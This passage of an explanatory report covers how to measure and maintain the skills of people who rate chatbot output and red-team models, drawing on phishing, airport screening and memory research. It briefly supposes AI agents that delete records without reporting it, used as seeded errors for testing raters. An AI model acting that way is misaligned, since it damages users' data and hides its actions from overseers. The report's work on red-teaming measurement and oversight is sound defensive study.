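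People who attack and defend ordinary computer networks also face changing targets, so how well they retain their skills could be a rough guide to how fast red-teamers forget a search strategy. But it would be a poor guide to the rest of red-teaming skill. If Inie is right that cybersecurity experts had little advantage when they first attacked chatbots, much of what they remembered from their old work was of little use.

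## How to measure transfer and retention

To tell forgetting from a failure to transfer, a developer has to test raters on several kinds of cases at several times. The developer also has to test an untrained group, because people improve just by taking tests.

### The design

Suppose a developer trains raters to judge a chatbot's answers about common drugs and expects to move them to agent transcripts later. Testing whether the training still helps after the move would take six steps.

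1. Collect a large pool of test cases with reference ratings and divide it at random into three sets. Each set should have the same number of cases of each kind, from close to the training to far from it.
2. Test everyone on one set (the pre-test).
3. Assign people at random either to take the course or to spend the same time on unrelated work.
4. Test everyone on a second set straight afterwards.
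5. Wait six months, during which nobody rates anything, and test everyone on the third set without feedback.
6. Vary the order of the sets from person to person, so that each set serves equally often as the first, second and third test.

The new cases should depart from the training one change at a time. The first group might be answers about drugs that the course didn't mention, and the second might be advice spread over a ten-turn conversation. Next could come short agent transcripts about prescriptions, and then 60-step transcripts about appointments and records. If scores stay steady for conversations but drop for short transcripts, raters are probably struggling with the change from judging advice to judging actions, and the developer can add practice on judging actions.

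The sixth step prevents an easier second set from being mistaken for learning. Bad News is an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in India, who became better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing (d = 0.45). But everyone saw the same first set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar study with 150 people, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement.

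The order of the headlines may not explain the earlier result, though, because people who saw them in the original order didn't improve either. Each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, so a few unusual headlines could have had a large effect on scores. Neither study had an untrained group, which would have shown how much scores changed without the game.

Some participants also don't return for delayed tests. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on how long the effects of lessons in resisting misinformation last. In the first, 24% of participants missed the test planned for 10 days after the lesson, and 48% missed the one planned for 30 days. If the raters who have forgotten most are the least willing to come back, the delayed score will be too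 high. The developer can check for this by comparing the earlier scores of those who returned with the scores of those who didn't.

### Two ratios

The results of such a study can be reduced to two numbers:

- retention ratio = (delayed score − pre-test score) ÷ (immediate score − pre-test score)
- transfer ratio = gain on new cases ÷ gain on cases like those in training

Suppose the trained raters have these average scores:

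| | Before training | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Agent transcripts | 60% | 70% | 67% |

On common drugs, the raters gained 20 percentage points and kept 14 after six months, so retention is 14/20, or 70%. On transcripts, they gained 10 points just after the course, so transfer is 10/20, or 50%. They kept 7 of those 10 points after six months, so retention is also 70%. The weak score on transcripts after six months is therefore due more to limited transfer than to forgetting.

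Accounting for the untrained group's scores can change both ratios. If untrained raters went from 60% to 64% on common drugs just by getting used to the test, and stayed there, the course itself added 16 points at first and 10 points later, so retention is about 63%.

Maertens and colleagues' first experiment gives a real example. Some people read a warning about a misleading petition on climate change, while a control group sorted words. Later, everyone saw the misleading message and estimated what share of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. The warned group's estimates were more accurate than the control group's by 0.74 standard deviations straight away, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. Dividing the later effects by the first gives retention of roughly 52% and 38%.

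Ratios can mislead when the original gain is small. A rater who scored 60% before training, 61% after it and 65% later has a retention ratio of 500%. Averaging everyone's scores before dividing is better than averaging the individual ratios. The developer should also report the scores themselves, since keeping all of a two-point gain is worth less than keeping half of a 20-point one. If people already score 95% on a new kind of case before training, they can gain at most five points, so a low transfer ratio would show only that the cases were too easy.

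### How uncertain one rater's score is

For a single rater, both ratios are close to useless unless the tests are very long. Suppose each test has 100 items of the same kind. If a rater can judge 80% of such items correctly, their score on any one test has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100), or 4.0 percentage points. At 74% accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.4²), or 5.9 points.

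A fall from 80% to 74% is therefore about one standard error. A rater whose skill hadn't changed would show a fall that large about one time in six. The retention ratio is even less certain because it depends on three scores. For one rater with scores of 60%, 80% and 74%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17% to 123%, so the rater may have lost most of the gain or none of it.

Each test would need about 390 items for a six-point fall to equal two standard errors. Testing more people is usually more practical. If 50 raters each answer 100 items drawn at random from the pool, and the amount they really forget has a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error of their average fall is about 1.4 points. An average fall of six points would then be clear evidence of forgetting, though it would not show which raters had forgotten most.

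### Keeping relearning out of the delayed test

To limit the effect of relearning during the delayed test, the developer should withhold feedback, report the first 20 or so items separately, and present the different kinds of case in random order. If answers about common drugs always come first, raters warm up on them before reaching the transcripts.

A developer could measure how fast the skill fades by testing the same people after one month and again after six, but the first test would give them practice for the second. To address this, Tatel describes a design with three groups, one tested only after the first interval, one only after the second, and one after both. Suppose the raters tested twice score 76% at six months and those tested once score 70%. The extra test added six points, and 70% is the better estimate of what people retain without practice. Maertens and colleagues used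 a simpler version, randomly assigning people to a separate group for each delay and testing each person only once after the lesson.

Some evidence suggests that repeated testing helps people retain what they learned. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarises earlier work by Maertens's team in which the benefits of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months, but lasted for three months when people were tested repeatedly. A company that tests its raters every month would therefore get a poor estimate of how much they would forget without the tests.

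Measuring how quickly a rater relearns a skill can also reveal learning that a first test misses. If the medical rater needed 30 practice items to reach the pass mark during the course and 10 to reach it again six months later, relearning took two-thirds less practice. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Richard Atkinson, one of the paper's authors, relearned lists of words from his dissertation experiments after 67 years. He did not recognise the words, yet he relearned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one. This is one person's result on a memory task, but a rater who at first seems to have forgotten everything could also have retained some learning.

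The developer should use the same instructions and time limits at every test. It should also record how long people take, to account for the trade-off between speed and accuracy that *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns about.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory defines sensitivity and threshold exactly. It assumes that each answer seems dangerous to the rater to some degree. Harmful answers seem more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags every answer that seems more dangerous than some threshold. Sensitivity is the difference between how dangerous harmful and harmless answers seem on average, and it doesn't depend on where the rater sets the threshold.

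The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of harmful answers that the rater flags (hits), and F is the share of safe answers that the rater flags by mistake (false alarms). The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose the medical rater had these results:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 90% |
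| False alarms | 20% | 36% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.36 = 1.64 |

By this measure the rater's skill hardly changed, but the rater became more willing to call an answer harmful. A test containing only harmful answers would have shown a ten-point improvement. The change could produce many false alarms in ordinary work, where harmful answers are rare. Among 10,000 answers of which 100 are harmful, the rater would catch ten more harmful answers in July but wrongly flag almost 1,600 more safe ones.

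Training often seems to make people more suspicious of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise a reanalysis of earlier studies of the game Bad News, which found this in all but two cases. Earlier researchers had looked at average ratings, sometimes only for false headlines, and general suspicion lowers those too. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that general suspicion can also look like better judgement if the false test items seem believable at first and the true ones seem doubtful.

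But d′ assumes that impressions of harmful answers vary as much as impressions of safe ones, which may not be true for raters. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested the same assumption for airport screeners. In their first experiment, 31 screeners searched some bags normally and others with instructions to call for a second search more readily. The instructions should have changed only the screeners' threshold, but d′ fell. A second experiment with 124 screeners suggested that impressions of dangerous bags vary about twice as much as impressions of safe ones. This may be because some threats are much easier to see than others.

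Harmful answers probably vary in the same way, since a fatal dose is easier to notice than a missing warning. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure, dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)], where s is the spread for safe cases divided by the spread for dangerous ones. With s = 0.5, the medical rater scores 1.60 in January and 1.85 in July, which looks like a gain in skill. The same results can therefore reflect either a change of threshold or a gain in skill, depending on s, which nobody has measured for people who rate AI output.

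The developer can avoid guessing the value of s by asking the rater for a confidence level with each verdict, from "certainly safe" to "certainly harmful". Each level works as a separate threshold, so a single test gives several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. These pairs form a curve when plotted, and the area under it measures how well the rater tells safe answers from harmful ones.

### What agreement can show

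All these measures require known correct answers. Projects without them often measure agreement between raters instead, but raters can agree and be wrong. If ten raters read only the closing message of a transcript, they will all miss the deleted record and still agree perfectly. Accuracy scores can have the same weakness, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) acknowledges, because the reference labels also come from fallible people.

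Statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as kappa, can be confusing when one rating is very common. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 answers as harmful, but never flag the same one. They agree on 90 answers, but they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa is a better guide here than the 90% agreement rate, because the raters' job is to find harmful answers and they disagree on every answer that either one flagged.

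In *TRACE* (2026), three raters confirmed or rejected proposed labels, and 98.1% of verdicts fell into one category. The paper uses raw agreement as its main evidence because kappa can be very low in such cases even if raters judge well. That is reasonable, but raters who confirmed every label without reading would also agree almost perfectly. A developer can tell careful raters from careless ones only by including enough labels that raters should reject.

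*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used three checks when people rated how similar two AI-written responses were. Agreement between raters was modest for similarity of meaning (an alpha of 0.33) and better for similarity of form (0.61). When raters saw a pair a second time, their new rating was always within one point of the old one on the five-point scale. These results suggest that each rater had a fairly stable view of what counts as the same meaning, but that views differed between raters. The third check used pairs of identical responses, for which there was a right answer.

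### Hidden repeats

To detect drift, a developer can show raters some items a second time without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of AI models' overuse of the phrase "rather than". Two researchers each read 1,000 sentences containing it and labelled each use as annoying or legitimate. There was no right answer, so comparing the annotators' labels with their own earlier ones was the best available check on drift.

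The annotators labelled the sentences in two batches, on different days. In each batch, 40 sentences from early in the annotator's order appeared again later under a new identifier, making 80 repeats per annotator. The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%), and the second to 67 (84%).

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a rater is just inconsistent, changes in each direction should roughly cancel out, but if the rater's threshold has moved, most changes will go one way. Neither annotator's changes are evidence of drift. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away.

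Yet the second annotator's standard may well have changed between batches. They found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with a flat rate within each batch. The repeated sentences could not have revealed this jump because each was repeated within the same batch. The jump may be partly chance, since the trend across all of the second annotator's work was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

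Even repeating items from one batch in the next might have missed it, because a rise from 5.6% to 10.0% would change only three or four labels out of 80, too few to tell from ordinary inconsistency. The developer should therefore have the medical rater re-rate January's answers in July, and include more borderline answers than a random sample would. Zamaraeva and colleagues also shuffled old and new papers together, so a shift in either annotator's standard should have affected both kinds about equally and done little harm to the comparison between them.

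Raters will be more consistent on some repeated items than on their work as a whole. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), whose author labelled medieval Latin documents alone, checked the labels of phrases that recurred weeks or months apart. The labels matched at least 99% of the time. The paper calls this figure an upper bound on consistency, because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently, and notes that a second annotator might have labelled them differently.

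Very high consistency can even be a warning sign, because a crowdworker who never changes a borderline rating may be pasting the items into a chatbot. Shvets compared an expert's repeated labels of Sumerian myths with those of language models, and proposes that labels as stable as a model's may have come from one. This is still a hypothesis, since the study had only one human reader.

### Seeded test items

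Test items hidden in ordinary work show what people do when they don't know they are being tested. Airports use one such method, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then gives feedback.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports use results from threat image projection to identify weak screeners. Under EU rules, a screener who finds too few of the fake threats it inserts into X-ray images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

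The method assumes that screeners can't tell a fake threat from a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing fake threats, taken from 14 machines at one airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, including 65% of those in which the threat appeared among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in which it appeared in a bag.

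Screeners could therefore score well partly by learning to spot fakes, which would not help them find a real bomb. The 34% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the screeners had just spent an hour learning about these flaws and knew that every image contained a fake threat. When asked for a general impression, they said only 14% of the images looked artificial. The airport's screeners found 88% of fake threats on average, but the study doesn't show how many they would have found if all the images had been realistic.

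To test raters, a developer could take real transcripts, add one error to each and mix them into the raters' ordinary work. An error added by hand may stand out, for instance if the agent deletes a record for no reason that fits the rest of the transcript. To check for this, the developer can give a few other people a mix of altered and ordinary transcripts and ask them which were altered. If they do better than chance, the altered transcripts need more work.

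Airports' use of the method suggests two further changes. A screener could raise the number of fake threats they find by calling for more searches, so the developer should also measure raters' false alarms by seeding transcripts that experts have confirmed are fine. Seeded items meant to measure retention should give no feedback, because feedback trains the rater.

### Separating a red-teamer's skill from the target's difficulty

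A simple model can separate the two:

log-odds of success = skill − difficulty

*CWE-bench* (2026) uses the Rasch model to compare AI agents on 250 computer security tasks. The model sets the log-odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 when success and failure are equally likely. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for strong, middling and weaker agents. It can separate ability from difficulty because different agents attempted the same tasks.

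Suppose the pharmacist succeeds in 50% of attempts against the January chatbot and 20% against the July version. The log-odds fell from 0 to −1.39. That could mean that the pharmacist's skill fell by 1.39, that the chatbot became harder to break by 1.39, or anything in between. (OpenAI's hardened version of GPT-5-Mini was about 1.5 units harder than the original, on the assumption that equally skilled people attacked each.)

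To find out, the developer needs a target that doesn't change, such as a frozen copy of the January chatbot. If the pharmacist still succeeds in 50% of attempts against the copy in July, the whole drop is due to the new version. If the rate against the copy is 35%, the log-odds have fallen from 0 to −0.62, so 0.62 of the drop is due to lost skill and the other 0.77 is due to the new version being harder.

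The pharmacist may remember what worked on the January chatbot, which would make the frozen copy too easy to attack. A better reference is a frozen model that the pharmacist has never attacked, with new tasks each time. The developer can compare that model's difficulty with the January chatbot's by having other red-teamers attack both. If the frozen model's weights are published, outside researchers can use it too.

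The model simplifies each person's skill to a single number. A trick might work well on one company's chatbots and not at all on another's, so using several reference models is safer than using one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the success of AI attackers depended on how capable they were compared with the target, which gives some support to the idea of a difference between attacker and target.

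The definition of success also has to stay the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a precisely defined probability that depends partly on who or what judges the result. If the judge in July were stricter than the one in January, the pharmacist's success rate would fall even if the pharmacist's skill and the target hadn't changed. If the developer counts the tasks in which at least one attack succeeded, the number of attempts allowed per task should also stay the same.

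#### Breadth and novelty

A red-teamer can have a high success rate by repeating one trick, so the developer should also measure breadth, the number of types of failure each person finds. Reviewers who don't know who found each failure can sort the failures into types, such as wrong doses, missing warnings and leaked records. People who report more failures usually cover more types, so a fair comparison uses the same number of failures from each person, such as 20 chosen at random.

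Novelty is the share of those types that were missing from both the training examples and the developer's list of known problems. It measures transfer, since a red-teamer who only copies attacks from the course will score zero. The developer needs a dated copy of the list, because a failure that was new in January may be on the list by July. Reviewers should also try to reproduce each new failure several times, because a chatbot may give a harmful answer once and then refuse the same request.

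## When and how to refresh training

Suppose the medical rater matched the reference rating on 80% of test answers in January and on 70% in July. Before choosing a refresher course, the developer needs to know why the score fell, because training that fixes one cause can make another worse.

### Three reasons to retrain

If a rater's skill has faded because they spent several months on other work, they need practice with feedback on the kinds of answer they used to rate well.

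A rater who has kept working since training may still notice every error but have become more lenient. More practice at finding errors would not help much. Scoring some benchmark answers, seeing the reference ratings and discussing the reasons for them should correct the leniency faster.

The guidelines or the model may also have changed. Suppose January's guidelines told raters to mark down any medical answer that didn't advise the user to see a doctor. By June the chatbot gives that advice even to people who ask about sunscreen, so the developer drops the rule. A rater who has applied it thousands of times may keep doing so without noticing. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. A refresher that reused January's practice cases would strengthen the habit the developer wants to remove.

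Madhavan and Gonzalez's baggage experiment gives some support for this concern, because students did worse during practice when objects switched between dangerous and harmless. They had only ten bags to get used to each set of threats. Months of applying one rule could cause more interference, and the most experienced raters might be the worst affected, but this is a guess.

| Cause | Likely pattern in a test | Remedy |
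|---|---|---|
| Faded skill | Lower sensitivity, which recovers with practice | Practice with feedback |
| Shifted standard | Similar sensitivity, different threshold | Benchmark answers with reference ratings and reasons |
| New guidelines | Errors mostly where the old and new rules disagree | Old and new ratings side by side, then practice on such cases |
| New model | Errors mostly on kinds of output the old model didn't produce | Practice on the new model's output |

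To check for interference, the developer could give the rater 20 answers on which the old and new guidelines agree and 20 on which they disagree. A rater who gets 16 of the first set right and 8 of the second is probably still using the old rules. If the rater instead gets 12 right in each set, the problem is probably more general.

### How long phishing training lasts

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies train employees to recognise them and then send fake ones as a test. Like raters, these employees have to spot deceptive cases that keep changing. But raters probably pay more attention, because judging output is their job, whereas checking emails for fraud interrupts most employees' work.

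Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German land survey office where all employees had to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Volunteers then judged whether 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, were genuine. The researchers tested different people each time, so nobody in the table had taken the test before. The last column gives the retention ratio.

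| Time of test | People | Sensitivity (d′) | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Just after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months later | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the benefit lasted four months and had worn off by six, because sensitivity was significantly above its starting level at four months but not at six. But about a third of the gain remained at six months, and the groups were too small to show whether the remaining gain was real. The difference between 1.60 and 1.45 could easily be chance.

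The 161 people tested between four and twelve months averaged about 1.48, so they had kept 37% of the gain and were roughly 2.3 standard errors above the starting level. It seems more likely that people lost over half of the gain within four months and kept much of the rest for the year. This is uncertain because the first two groups attended later tutorials than the others and may have differed from them.

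In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022) tried to narrow down the best time for a reminder by testing students after five months. The students took an online version of the course and had to pass exercises after each chapter. Their sensitivity rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and was still 2.47 five months later, so they kept 86% of the gain. The exercises may have helped, but so may seeing the same emails in all three tests. Only 16 of the 46 people who started provided usable results, and those who stayed may have been keener than the rest.

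The students also had a large loss that their overall score didn't show. They learned to spot web addresses unrelated to the company that supposedly sent the email, and still caught all of them after five months. But their detection of slightly misspelt addresses, such as "vodafon.de", rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%. A refresher for these students should concentrate on misspelt addresses. Similarly, the medical rater might remember to look for missing warnings but stop noticing when a dose is in milligrams instead of micrograms.

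### Whether reminders help

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave other employees a reminder that took most of them under ten minutes. Each employee got a text, a shorter text, a video or a pair of interactive example emails. Sensitivity right afterwards was 1.56 for the shorter text and between 1.61 and 1.80 for the others. A year after the tutorial, employees who had seen the video or the interactive examples were still significantly better than employees had been before any training.

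The researchers therefore recommend those two reminders, but this comparison combines the effects of the reminder and the tutorial. People who had no reminder scored 1.45 at six months. The other groups differed from that by at most 0.35, which could be chance in groups of this size. At twelve months, scores were 1.73 with the video, 1.69 with the interactive examples and 1.55 with no reminder. The experiment doesn't establish that short reminders help, though they may well do so and take little effort.

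### Training in ordinary work

The people in these two studies knew they were looking for phishing. Studies that send fake phishing emails during ordinary work have mostly found smaller benefits.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation in California. All employees had to take an online security course once a year, on dates that varied from person to person. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked the fake links about as often as those who had last taken it over a year earlier.

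The study had no group that had never taken the course, so this result could appear either if the course didn't help or if its benefit lasted all year. A benefit that lasted all year seems unlikely, given how much sensitivity fell within months in the German study.

Ho and colleagues also studied embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a fake link immediately sees a lesson. They randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of the training or to a control group that saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of people fell for the least convincing one and 30.8% for the most convincing.

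Most employees in the trained groups got little or no training. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, typically about 10% in any one test. Over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. If about a third of employees had seen a lesson by a typical month, an average benefit of 1.7 points would mean about five points per employee who had seen one. This rough calculation suggests that the training failed partly because it didn't reach most employees.

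People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than people who saw one but didn't finish. Completing a one-page text lesson brought no such benefit. Ho and colleagues think this suggests the interactive lessons taught something, because people who finished either kind should have done better if conscientiousness explained the result. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who did may have been more conscientious than those who finished a text lesson.

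*Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial with 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Some watched short videos and took a quiz, others also did exercises with feedback, and a control group had no training. Within three months, each person received one fake phishing email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained employees.

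The title is stronger than the evidence. The control group had only 462 people, because the company wanted most employees trained. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks after training to 3.5 points more. That range includes the 1.7-point improvement in the healthcare trial, so the two results don't conflict, and both make a large benefit unlikely.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports much more positive results. The study followed about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Employees received up to ten fake phishing emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) also found that click rates kept falling over about a year.

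Tóth and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, and the emails changed from month to month. One email fooled 36% of recipients and two fooled nobody, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the fall in the share of people fooled.

They also report that about 70% of people who failed once never failed again, and credit the immediate feedback. But most people who failed would do so only once even if they learned nothing. If everyone received ten emails and had the average 5.1% chance of falling for each, 78% of those who failed at all would fail exactly once.

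These studies conflict partly because the German tests measured how well people can spot phishing when they are looking for it, while the fake emails measured what people do when they are busy. The trials with control groups also give a better estimate of the effect of training than a falling failure rate does. Compulsory training may still work better than a page that people can close, but showing this would require a control group. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) describes the effectiveness of these tests as hotly debated.

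Raters fall between the two settings. A developer can pay them to complete their practice, which removes one of the main problems in the healthcare trial. But a rater who does well in a refresher may still skim transcripts the next day, so the developer should judge the refresher by how raters perform on test items hidden in their ordinary work.

A simple warning may work as well as a lesson. Ho and colleagues summarise a related experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), in which people who received embedded training did no better than those who only got an email about the consequences of failing again. Before paying for a course, a developer could test a one-line notice such as "Agents have recently been deleting records without reporting it".

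### Spacing and retrieval

People usually remember more if they spread practice over several sessions instead of doing it all at once. The best gap between sessions depends on how long they need to remember the material. Cepeda and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught more than 1,350 people obscure facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test one week later, the best gap was 20% to 40% of that week, or about one to three days. For a test a year later, it was 5% to 10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

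The best gap before review grew with the delay before the test, but more slowly than the delay did. If the same applies to the medical rater, who needs the skill for a year, the first review should come about a month after the course, well before the six-month reminder in the German study. However, the experiment tested memory for facts, which is different from judging answers, and it included only one review.

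There is less evidence on how to space a whole series of refreshers. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* describes an eight-month experiment in which more than 8,000 employees followed one of three schedules for embedded phishing training. Luo reports that an expanding schedule was best for retention, but the sentence reporting this lists expanding among the schedules that did worse, presumably by mistake, and Luo gives no figures. This is too weak a basis for a developer to choose a schedule.

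How people review also matters. Retrieval practice means trying to recall an answer before seeing it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more than the others after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

A rater practices retrieval by scoring an answer and explaining the score before seeing the reference rating. Rereading the guidelines is closer to what the other students did. Retrieval probably also needs feedback if the rater has begun to make mistakes. In Reinheimer's study, 20 people took the email test at six months without a reminder and again at twelve. They scored 1.43, no better than people tested only at twelve months.

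### When training time pays for itself

Every hour of training is an hour in which a rater produces no usable ratings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, give a simple rule for when the trade is worthwhile. Let *a* be accuracy before training and *b* accuracy after it, and suppose a training task costs as much as a working task. A trained worker who does *L* training tasks and *W* working tasks gets *bW* right. The same budget would pay an untrained worker for *W* + *L* working tasks, of which *a*(*W* + *L*) would be right. Training produces more correct work if:

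*bW* > *a*(*W* + *L*), or *W*/*L* > *a*/(*b* − *a*)

If training raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the break-even threshold is seven working tasks for each training task (0.70/0.10). Out of eight tasks, an untrained rater gets 5.6 right on average, and so does a rater who spends one of the eight on training and gets 80% of the other seven right.

Sun and colleagues showed volunteers ten pictures of flowers, asked whether each was a particular kind, and then revealed the answers. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 79% in one experiment and from 65% to 85% in the other. At those rates, volunteers would make up for the time spent on training after 2.3 and 3.3 working tasks per training task, respectively. Most rater training brings smaller gains, so raters have to do more work afterward to justify it.

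The rule assumes that the gain lasts. If people keep an average share *r* of it while they work, the threshold becomes *a*/(*r*(*b* − *a*)).

| Average share of the gain kept | Average accuracy | Working tasks needed per training task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 7 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 75% | 14 |
| 33% | 73.3% | 21 |

A rater who trains in January but has nothing to rate until July may have lost half the gain by then, which would double the threshold. Holding the course in late June would be cheaper.

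The same rule can help decide when to hold a refresher. If the medical rater's accuracy has slipped from 80% to 78%, and the refresher restores it, making up for the time spent on each training task takes 39 working tasks, or 780 ratings for a 20-item refresher. If accuracy has slipped to 74%, it takes about 250 ratings. Both figures would be higher if the restored skill fades again. By this measure, frequent refreshers are a poor use of time for raters who are still doing well.

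The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a refresher that helps the rater catch one fatal dose may be worth far more than the ratings it displaced. On the other hand, training items cost more than ordinary ones if an expert has to write the answers, and the threshold doubles if they cost twice as much.

### Fixed dates or test results

A developer can retrain everyone on fixed dates or retrain individuals when their test results fall. A fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it will retrain some raters too early and others too late. Reinheimer and colleagues note that security standards usually require a reminder every twelve months, by which time the employees they studied had lost more than half of what they gained.

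Retraining people based on their results puts the effort where it seems to be needed, but a single failure is a poor trigger. Embedded phishing training teaches employees when they fail a test, and in the healthcare trial it left out many people who needed help. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had failed at least one test, including hundreds who had passed the first seven. The University of South Florida (2025) reports that a study co-authored by its researcher Dezhi Yin found that employees learn better when everyone gets a message explaining the test, including those who didn't fall for it. If one rater misses a deleted record, the developer should probably send the explanation to the whole team.

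Longer tests still give false alarms. Suppose the developer hides 100 test items in each rater's work every month and retrains anyone who scores below 75%. A rater whose true accuracy is still 80% has about a 9% chance of scoring that low in any month and about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once a year. Requiring a second low score on 100 fresh items before retraining cuts the yearly chance of needless retraining to about 9%. A rater whose accuracy has fallen to 70% would fail both sets about 70% of the time, and the following month's tests would probably catch most of the rest.

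A test can only reveal the problems it covers. A rater could score 85% overall while missing most errors of one kind, as Berens's students did with misspelt addresses. Some serious harms are so rare that a monthly test may contain none. These gaps are a good reason to combine the two approaches, as European airports do for their screeners.

### A schedule for the medical rater

The schedule below combines both approaches. None of its timings comes from a study of people who rate AI output, so the last column shows which parts rest on evidence and which are judgements.

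| When | What the rater does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About a month after the course | Scores 20 new answers, seeing the reference rating and reason after each | Evidence on spacing and retrieval, from people learning facts and passages |
| Every month | Scores 100 hidden test items during ordinary work, without feedback | Calculation for the number of items; judgement for the interval |
| After two low scores in a row | Practises the kinds of error they missed, with feedback | Evidence that practice with feedback improves ratings; judgement for the 75% cut-off |
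| Every six months | Scores and discusses benchmark answers with the team, including rare harms | Evidence of fading from phishing training; judgement for the date |
| After a month or more away | Scores 20 answers with feedback before their ratings count | Evidence of relearning in other skills; judgement for the length of break |
| Before new guidelines take effect | Compares old and new ratings, then practises where they differ | Mostly judgement |
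| Before moving to agent transcripts | Takes a new course using transcripts with known errors | Evidence that skills carry over better when training resembles the task |

One hundred hidden items a month make up 5% of the work of a full-time rater who scores 2,000 answers, but half the work of someone who scores 200. For the second rater, the developer could use 20 items a month and combine five months of results, or pool the results of several raters to see whether the team as a whole is getting worse.

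The six-month session is the easiest part to cut if the monthly scores are steady and cover every important kind of error. The session before a guideline change is the hardest to replace, because raters who keep applying an old rule may see no sign of the error, as happened with the IBM annotators who kept repeating the wrong procedure. The developer should remove the old rule from the rating form and every practice case, and the next month's hidden items should include answers affected by the change.

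Refresher training for the pharmacist who red-teams the chatbot should depend more on the chatbot's release dates than on a fixed calendar. Before testing each new version, the pharmacist needs an up-to-date list of the failures the developer has tried to fix, and time to explore how the new version behaves. If releases are far apart, the pharmacist could occasionally practice on a model they have never attacked, which would exercise their search strategy without rehearsing tricks that no longer work.
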